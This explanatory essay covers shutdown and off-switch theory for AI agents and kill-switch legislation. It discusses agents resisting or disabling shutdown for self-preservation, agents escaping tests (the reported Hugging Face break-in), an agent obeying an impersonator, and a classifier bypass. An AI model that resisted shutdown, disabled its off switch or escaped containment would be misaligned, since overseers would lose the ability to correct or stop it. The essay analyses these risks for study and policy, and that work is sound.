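The stops that work well on machines, plants and trains depend on six conditions:

1. Designers know the hazard well enough to prepare for it.
2. They have identified a safe state and a way to reach it.
3. The control is within reach, in time to matter.
4. Someone has the authority to use it and is willing to.
5. Someone tests it regularly.
6. The machine doesn't respond strategically to being stopped.

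Automatic shutdowns and dead-man's controls can relax the fourth condition, because they don't need anyone to decide in the moment. Testing is easy to neglect, since a stop that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. For a device that fails at random and stays broken until the next test, engineers use an approximation:

share of time out of order ≈ failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

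If an emergency stop button fails on average once in 50 years and someone tests it every year, it will be out of order about 1% of the time. With a test every ten years, that rises to nearly 10%. The 1996 edition of ISO 13850 accordingly told designers to consider periodic testing for stops that people rarely use.

These tests are informative because the machine has no stake in the result. As Perez points out, a train resists stopping only through momentum, and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics. The Triton malware interfered with a safety system because people wrote it to do so. An engineer who tests an escalator's stop button can expect it to work the same way in an emergency. That expectation is less reliable for a system that can tell a test from an emergency and act differently.

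## The off button in AI safety theory

In AI safety theory, an off button is an idealised signal that a person uses to tell an agent to stop. Theorists study what the agent could gain by obeying the signal, blocking it or causing it to be sent.

Alan Turing (1951) made the best-known early remark about switching off a thinking machine in *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk, to make a point about human pride. He said that such a machine might come to think better than people do, and that even if people kept it subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He added that people faced a similar humiliation from the possibility of being surpassed by the pig or the rat, but no longer troubled themselves about it.

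Turing mentioned turning off the power as a concession in a remark about human pride. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the passage without Turing's mention of the pig and the rat, and discusses how hard it would be to implement "Turing's idea". Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats the remark as satire on the newspaper alarm of the time, partly because Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, but he did so in a different talk. Gonçalves (2023) quotes both talks in *Irony with a Point* and thinks Turing was using irony to make a serious argument. The later mathematics does not depend on what Turing meant.

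Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that some machines act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to intervene before they finish. He argued that anyone who uses such a machine should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns. Knight Capital's runaway trading software fits this warning well and, like the broom, did nothing to protect itself from being stopped.

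Later theorists considered agents that would resist being switched off. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation helps with almost any goal, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The argument doesn't assume that the robot fears death. In this literature, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses it, and an agent that reliably chooses whatever gets the coffee delivered will avoid being switched off.

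In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described the kind of agent they wanted, which they called corrigible. According to Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), such an agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Soares and colleagues tried to achieve part of this by adjusting an agent's goals. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result Soares's group achieved was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

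### Interrupting a learner

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most numerical reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, examined what happens when a person keeps stopping such a program while it learns. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because the outdoor job matters more. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. An outdoor trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

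"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry in boxes from outside, which is more important and earns a larger reward. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot can learn from these interruptions to stay inside, even though the person only meant to protect it and the outdoor boxes still matter more. A robot that can reach its own off button might learn something worse, such as to disable the button.

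Whether this bias appears depends on how the program updates its estimates. Two common algorithms both take the reward just received and add an estimate of what comes next:

- Q-learning adds the value of the best next action.
- Sarsa adds the value of the next action the agent actually takes.

Suppose the program treats a shutdown as an action that somebody forces on the robot once it is outside. Q-learning ignores the forced action and credits the trip with the best one, carrying the box, so the trip keeps its value of 1. Sarsa averages in the shutdowns and arrives at 0.5. (This leaves aside everything that happens after the trip.)

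Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", which means that any bias from interruptions disappears in the long run. The agent comes to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, but they made it so with a small change to its update. When somebody interrupts the agent, the modified update uses an action the agent would have chosen for itself.

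They also proved a version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They offered this proof as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

The guarantee has a cost that would trouble a machinery inspector. An agent that stopped at every press might never try some actions often enough to learn their value, so the button must sometimes fail during training. In one of the paper's schedules, the agent obeys a press with this probability:

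chance of obeying = 1 − c ÷ ln(t)

Here t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but leaves the agent less chance to explore. The schedule has to work even if an operator tries to interrupt at every step, so a rarely pressed button could probably become reliable much sooner.

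Orseau and Armstrong were also unsure whether their result extends to policy-search algorithms, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers now mostly use such algorithms to train language models by reinforcement learning. Another problem is that an agent that expects no more interruptions won't prepare for one. If its owner switches it off at 2 a.m. every night, it should ideally put its work in order first, but Orseau and Armstrong thought that getting it to do so might need a completely different solution.

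The original problem returns when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car gets more reward for arriving sooner, so it learns to follow too closely. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it even when snow makes braking necessary. This can happen even if each car uses an algorithm that is safely interruptible by itself. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that the cars can avoid it if they can detect interruptions and exclude those moments from their learning.

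### Google's "big red button"

The paper's abstract says that an operator may now and then have to "press the big red button". Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, and journalists reported that Google was inventing the button. The researchers had assumed that such a button existed and studied its effect on learning.

Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I* gave the study's conclusion as "A big red button". Newsweek suggested that Google's button might one day save humanity. Myers (2016) called it a "kill switch" instead in the World Economic Forum article *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*. El Mhamdi and colleagues called the button description misleading, since "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge".

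Some reports were more accurate. TechRadar's *Don't panic* also used "kill switch", but explained that AI systems shouldn't want to disable the button. Business Insider wrote that the aim was to make sure agents don't learn "to prevent, or seek to prevent" people from taking control. The abstract's wording is "prevent (or seek!)", so the reporter missed the point that an agent shouldn't learn to invite interruptions either.

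These articles misread the paper, as anyone can confirm by checking them against the abstract. But the phrase came from the researchers themselves, and there is no sign that an engineer or official relied on the mistake.

### The off-switch game

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that designers had given the agent the right rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed instead that people can't write down exactly what they want. Their robot tries to get the best result for a person without being sure what that result would be.

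The robot can take a planned action at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The person knows the action's value, but the robot doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) puts this into a standard form by adding an imaginary player, Nature, who draws the action's value at random before the robot moves.

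Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being switched off is worth 0. The robot can expect:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a person who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot keeps its off switch because the person's decision gives it information, not because it has a separate goal of obeying.

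Now suppose the person chooses wrongly at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad:

value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This exceeds 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the person decides by tossing a coin, the decision gives the robot no information about whether to act. Deferring then yields 1, and the robot does better by disabling the switch and acting.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, a robot inclined to act should defer only if the person errs less often than the robot would by acting. A robot that is 95% sure its action is good would defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. If the possible loss were 100 instead of 10, the same robot would defer to anyone with an error rate below about 34%.

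Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their example of a person who shouldn't have the switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has the right objective, and the toddler couldn't tell whether the car was driving badly or the journey was just boring.

A robot that doubts its own judgement more than the evidence warrants does less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers therefore should not make the robot as unsure as possible. The result also depends on the person being the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

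### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley described the problem for agents more generally. He wanted an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He then proved three theorems about why such an agent is hard to design.

Thorstad explains the first. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Say those choices give a press a probability of 50%, 10% and 90%. If the agent values carrying on at 10 and being shut down at 4, it can expect:

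- leave: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7
- prevent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4
- press: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

An agent that values staying on more than being shut down will try to prevent people from pressing its off button. If it values being shut down more, it will try to get the button pressed. Only an agent that values both outcomes equally would leave the button alone, and any small improvement to one outcome would give it a reason to interfere.

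Thornley's other theorems, as Perez summarises them, concern two properties that make agents useful. An agent that discriminates finely between options will rarely be exactly indifferent to whether the button is pressed. A patient agent will sacrifice more to control the button. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of value a day for as long as it keeps running. An agent that discounts the future by 10% a day values this at 10 units, while one that discounts it by 1% a day values it at 100, so the second would sacrifice up to ten times as much to avoid a shutdown.

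The first theorem has six assumptions. Five are fairly standard conditions on rational choice, such as transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). The sixth, which most of the argument is about, is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterward.

### Replies to the theorems

Thorstad's main reply is that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to carry on in general but prefer to stop once asked. A request to stop may be evidence that something is about to go badly wrong, in which case carrying on no longer looks best. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also object to ignoring a request, and so violate the sixth assumption.

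Thornley argued that it would be difficult to train an agent to dislike tampering with its off button. Thorstad answers that this difficulty matters only if the agent is already willing to cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it not to, which is a much stronger claim than saying that agents won't always do what people want.

This is a good objection to using the theorem as evidence that AI will destroy humanity, but it is weaker as reassurance about ordinary failures. The point about evidence repeats the off-switch game's argument and depends on the same condition, that the agent must think the person knows something it doesn't. An agent confident that its owner has misread a bill or a log file would have little reason to stop.

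Other formal arguments count goals instead of analysing one agent. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. For each goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, they could make another by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. A sufficiently patient agent with the new goal avoids shutdown. With nine such states, at most one in ten goals would favour shutdown.

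Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because training carries over to similar cases. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one. In response to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related objection that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do with the values it has. Both objections seem right about the counting, but they leave open how many shutdown requests an agent must experience before it handles a new one well. Thorstad agrees that including such requests in training is sensible.

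### Designs that would accept a stop

Thornley himself proposes dropping the requirement that an agent rank every pair of outcomes. His agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. It tries to do well in both short and long runs, but has no preference between them. Slightly improving either one doesn't create a preference, as it would if the agent were exactly indifferent.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines in 2026, in small grid worlds where the agents could collect coins and delay their own shutdown. Training rewarded the agents for choosing evenly among the possible run lengths and for collecting as many coins as possible at each length. The agents came close to the best possible score on both.

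Thorstad objects that such agents waste opportunities. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or two in a long one. An ordinary agent delays the shutdown and gets two, while the new kind picks each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the long run offered 100 coins, the new kind would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the training score doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. The agent gives up much less if its owner sets the length of a run and can extend it.

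A simpler idea is to punish disobedience, but no finite penalty is sure to work. An agent that loses 1,000 points for ignoring a stop command and earns 1 point for each further day of work comes out ahead after 1,001 days. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon conclude in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that obeying the command must have absolute priority over every task. But an agent with that priority might abandon any amount of useful work to make disobedience very slightly less likely. Perez points out that the design also works only if the equipment around the agent can bring everything to a safe state.

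Perez also describes a proposal by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer to build an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. An agent too weak to achieve that would do its assigned work instead, while one strong enough to escape its containment would shut itself down. This would work like a pressure valve, but only if developers then stopped building stronger systems, which no design can guarantee.

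### What the button leaves out

These models mostly assume one agent, one signal, one well-informed person and an immediate effect. These assumptions are convenient, but all of them can fail for deployed AI agents.

An agent may have started subagents that keep running after it stops. *Human Control* (2023) therefore defines a system as shut down only when its subagents are shut down too. This definition makes the mathematics correct, but someone still has to find the subagents in order to stop them.

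A signal can also come from the wrong person. Perez reports a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent would have met a standard that required only that it be easy to stop. Orseau and Armstrong had anticipated this problem, noting that an agent should be interruptible only in the ways its designers specify, for example by a digitally signed message.

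The most doubtful assumption is that the person is well informed. In the off-switch game, the robot announces one action and waits, and the person can refuse it before anything happens. This is closer to an approval step than to an emergency stop, so the evidence on approval steps applies. If a person stopped 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's coding study did, and never stopped a good one, deferring to them in the example above would be worth about 2.5. If they also stopped one good action in ten, it would be worth 1.9, and the robot would do better by going ahead without them.

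Because the robot waits before acting, it is also easy to assume that shutdown takes effect immediately. A robot that has done nothing yet can stop without causing harm, so it is reasonable to give stopping a value of 0, but an agent halfway through moving a database can't stop as safely.

### The case for a simple button

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that their game left things out. They compared it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of two people who each gain by betraying the other although both would be better off cooperating. People accept that model even though it omits details such as prisoners' lawyers. *Human Control* gives a further reason to study a single yes-or-no instruction. A system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections, so solving this case probably helps a great deal in solving the harder ones.

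The simplification also exposed a problem that is easy to miss when a stop is described as hardware. Engineers who think of a stop as a device will try to make it sturdier, faster and easier to reach. None of that would have helped with the warehouse robot, because its button already worked perfectly and being stopped taught it to avoid the more important job. The remedy was to change the robot's learning rule. The theorists mostly assume away the problems that occupy machinery engineers, such as finding a safe state, and study a machine that has something to gain by not stopping.

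Experiments have found that some AI models sometimes resist being shut down, so the problem is no longer only theoretical. The theoretical models show that an agent can have a reason to interfere with its off button even if nobody programmed it to protect itself, and that this reason can disappear if the agent learns or values things differently. They don't show how common such resistance will be or how much harm it could do.

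## The kill switch in AI legislation

Legislators have been writing kill switches into AI proposals since at least 2017. The term has referred to a device on a robot, a way for recruiters to stop hiring software, and a government order that would take a chatbot offline for everyone.

Perez suggests four questions for comparing such powers: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies the interruption, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator. With an AI model, the developer may hold nearly all the records of what went wrong, so an official who could order a shutdown must either rely on the developer or act without knowing much. Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" obscures these questions because it makes the problem sound like building a reliable device.

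### Europe's stop buttons

The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics had an annex containing a model licence for designers. The licence called for robots to have "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. It didn't specify who could use the switch, on what grounds, or what the robot should do with anything it was holding. "Opt-out" is also an odd term, because a robot can endanger people who never opted in, such as a pedestrian in the path of a delivery robot. The resolution was not binding, and the licence never became law.

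The EU's AI Act is more careful. Under Article 14(4)(e), the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The European Commission's 2021 proposal included the button but didn't require a safe state. Parliament added that requirement in 2023, along with an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk, but negotiators later dropped the exception. Machinery engineers consider the safe-state condition essential, although the Act doesn't define a safe state for any kind of system.

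The clause lets the person the deployer has put in charge of oversight stop the system, and leaves that person to judge what evidence justifies stopping it. Like the rest of Article 14, it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

For AI that controls a drug pump, choosing a safe state is a serious design problem, because both stopping the drug and continuing it could hurt the patient. Software that ranks job applicants does nothing between requests, so stopping it only leaves people waiting, and the overseer's power to disregard a ranking matters more than a stop button. A general-purpose coding agent can delete a database in seconds, but it usually isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so the stop-button clause doesn't cover it.

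Article 93 of the Act also provides a way to stop an AI model, though it isn't called a button. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and agents, to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. This resembles a product recall more than an emergency stop. Outside Europe, Perez points to a Korean law on "intelligent informatization" that provides for an "emergency shutdown" of such services. In September 2026, the UK government refused to adopt a kill-switch requirement.

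### California's "full shutdown"

California's legislature passed a much more specific requirement, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as halting the model's training, the model itself and all modified versions, if the developer controlled them.

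That qualification mattered to developers of open-weight models, who publish the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can download and run it. They can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so a duty to do so would in effect have banned publication.

Under SB 1047, the developer would have decided when to use the shutdown, under conditions it wrote into its own safety plan. The state's attorney general could have gone to court, but no official could have ordered an immediate shutdown. The bill would also have required companies renting out very large amounts of computing power to be able to shut down whatever a customer was using to train or run a model covered by the bill.

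Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Two years later, Newsom was promoting a kill switch himself. His executive order N-9-26, of 18 September 2026, called for recommendations on AI oversight. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), the proposals under consideration included requiring companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models. The recommendations, published on 18 November, go further and would let state officials order a shutdown.

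Accounts of that power differ on when it would apply. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, reports that it would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that goes awry. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), which relays the governor's office, describes authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and doesn't mention a refusal. If the state must wait for a refusal, a law would need to specify how long a company may investigate before its delay counts as one.

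Under the recommendations, companies would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would license independent auditors and might assign them to companies, which now choose and pay their own. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

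None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Lost Coast Outpost quotes Governor-elect Xavier Becerra as promising to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The words "kill switch" appear only in its title. The rest of the bill refers to a "shutdown capability", which would require a covered company to be able to:

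- stop inference, meaning stop running the trained model to produce answers or actions
- end users' access to the model
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the model down

The bill doesn't define "shut down", so it isn't clear what shutting down a model adds to stopping inference, or whether it includes stopping training, as it did under SB 1047's definition. Although the title suggests a simple on/off switch, the bill also directs the Department of Homeland Security to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

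The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action would have to be proportionate, and the Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down
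- unintended conduct by the model that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
- the model's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the model pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Summaries of the bill have described this list of triggers both too narrowly and too broadly. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the power as applying when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm", but three of the four triggers require no harm. An agent that ignored an instruction while scheduling maintenance at a water plant might meet one of them even if the water was never affected.

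Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation made the opposite mistake when he praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill mentions credible risk only when it describes the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take. It allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened.

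A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

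Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million for other violations. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from a model in the previous calendar year, or about $1.4 million a day. For a company at that threshold, the maximum daily penalty for defying an order would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue from the model.

The revenue test creates a gap for new models. A model released in June earned nothing the previous year, so on a literal reading its developer isn't covered until the following year, however powerful the model is. The bill requires the department to update the definitions every year, so the department could close this gap, for example by counting successive versions of a model as one technology.

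The bill also doesn't require companies to test their shutdown capability, though the department could address testing in its rules. It excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. It has no procedure for ending a shutdown, whereas the emergency stop on a factory machine needs a deliberate reset.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Their press release presents the bill as a response to that incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, while the breach began in a test with an unreleased model. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before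 OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the mismatch.

By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wanted it passed in the "lame duck" weeks before the new Congress meets in January. If that fails, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat and his party will control both chambers. President Trump's position is harder to predict. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump said before the midterms he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

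### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted companies rather than the government to hold the switch. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required developers of advanced models to build in a way to shut the models down. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes Paul as asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis".

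Paul seems to have pictured a device in every product that uses AI. A better objection would have been that many products can depend on one model. If a developer shuts the model down, every prescription tool built on it stops, whether or not the tool has its own switch. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

Other bills deal with what happens before a shutdown. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in late June, would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop standards for tracking agents, identifying who built and runs them, and revoking their access. These bills may be as important as the kill switch, because an official can't sensibly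 stop an agent without knowing where it is and who owns it.

The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act would make the ability to defeat a kill switch a reason not to build a system. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the bill would ban systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running.

Congress could also limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the most advanced models, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast. That could deprive a state of the evidence it would need for a shutdown order, even if the order remained legal. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws, but no revised text had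 appeared by the end of the month.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government had already caused two AI models to be shut down without any kill-switch law. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 had programs called classifiers that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and sent them to a weaker model.

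The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around these safeguards, according to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

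The shutdown worked technically. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. A company that runs a model on servers it controls can usually stop serving it, with or without a statute.

Anthropic lacked a narrower control. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but it became a worldwide shutdown because the company couldn't tell them apart from other users. Lieu argued in an op-ed that the episode left "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". His bill would add intermediate steps, but a company can limit a suspension to one group of users only if it can identify them.

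The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the June order anyway. When people get around a model's safeguards, the model isn't pursuing an unintended goal, and nobody had shown that the workaround caused deaths or damage. Lieu and Moran nevertheless cite June as one of the two problems their bill addresses. They also say the Commerce Department used an export law "to shut down those systems", which describes the directive's effect but not its terms.

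The evidence was also in dispute. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and the directive remains unpublished. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it used a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

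Anthropic restored access in stages after training a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Restoring access was the most orderly part of the episode, and Perez observes that existing stop provisions almost entirely omit this step.

The withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and fix security flaws, a drawback that the word "kill" makes easy to forget. If an attacker had been exploiting one of those flaws at the time, switching off the model would have helped the attacker.

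### Where someone could intervene

June was a comparatively easy case because one company controlled both the models and access to them. Feldgoise and colleagues describe "intervention levels" at which someone could interrupt an AI system, from the chips and data centres it runs on to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner" with technical control, who may have no connection to the developer.

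Actions at the same level can be more or less drastic. In a data centre, the owner could disconnect one chip or the whole building. On a network, an operator could block one internet address or cut the connections between many. Other options include restricting the interface through which outside software uses a model, or blocking a harness, the program that lets a model use tools.

If a criminal is using a commercial model to attack a bank, the developer can close the account, and few other people will notice. If an agent has escaped from a test without its developer's knowledge and is running on rented servers in three countries, closing an account may do nothing. Three cloud companies may have to find and disconnect the right machines. If each has a 90% chance of succeeding within an hour, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is about 73%.

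Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want anyone issuing a shutdown order to identify the source of the incident, the least disruptive intervention that would stop it, and a way to check that it worked. They also want that person to know who controls the intervention and how to contact them, which may matter as much as having the legal power to order it.

The AI Kill Switch Act directs its emergency orders to companies that operate a powerful model and sell access to it. A cloud company that only rented out the machines wouldn't normally be covered, although SB 1047 would have given it a duty. Perez recommends that governments have emergency authority over cloud infrastructure too, because an agent could keep running there after its developer had done everything it could to stop it.

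### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. He had two language models from different laboratories separately code about 1,400 reported incidents, using a protocol he had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, roughly 80% involved no stop.

Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the coding showed that informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked legal authority or an institution able to act, while physical harms and AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. If that is right, a law requiring shutdown capability would help most with agents and less with something like a biased scoring system, which its owner could already switch off but had no duty to.

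The 80% figure covers only reported incidents, and a problem that somebody stops quickly is less likely to be reported, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often stopping fails in general. Suppose AI systems malfunction 1,000 times and operators stop 600 of the malfunctions. If 10% of the stopped cases and 60% of the others reach the news, a researcher will find 60 incidents with a stop and 240 without one. The researcher will then report no stop in 80% of incidents, although operators stopped most of the malfunctions.

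Using language models as coders adds some uncertainty. Two models from different laboratories are less likely to share a quirk than two copies of one model, but they are given the same reports and were probably trained on much of the same text. If a news story doesn't mention that an engineer took the system offline, both may record that nobody did, and their agreement will look like confirmation. It is even harder to code whether a stop would have been possible, since that requires judging something that didn't happen.

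Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. Some of the 40 may have had no reason to mention stopping, so the omissions were not necessarily oversights. Still, an official facing a runaway agent would often find no AI rule to apply.

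### The case for a minimum capability

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and supports the federal bill, argued in Lieu's press release that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

Bill Gates thinks the debate is misguided. Giella quotes him as saying that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" and become impossible to shut down, and that the discussion shows how "nontechnical" some people are. He would prefer mandatory monitoring.

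If companies can already shut their models down, a rule requiring this should be easy to meet, and it would discourage them from letting the ability lapse as their systems grow more complicated. Knight Capital needed a means of shutdown as well as monitoring, because its staff saw the position growing but had no procedure for halting the router.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network made a commercial argument in the same press release, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". Customers may trust an agent with more important work if they know somebody can halt it. A brake is also a better comparison for much of the bill than a kill switch, because the bill provides for slowing a model as well as stopping it. But under the bill a government department could apply the brakes from outside, whereas in a car the driver controls them.

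The press release also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. That support is a good reason for politicians to take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that a particular switch would work.

### Abuse, dependence and copies

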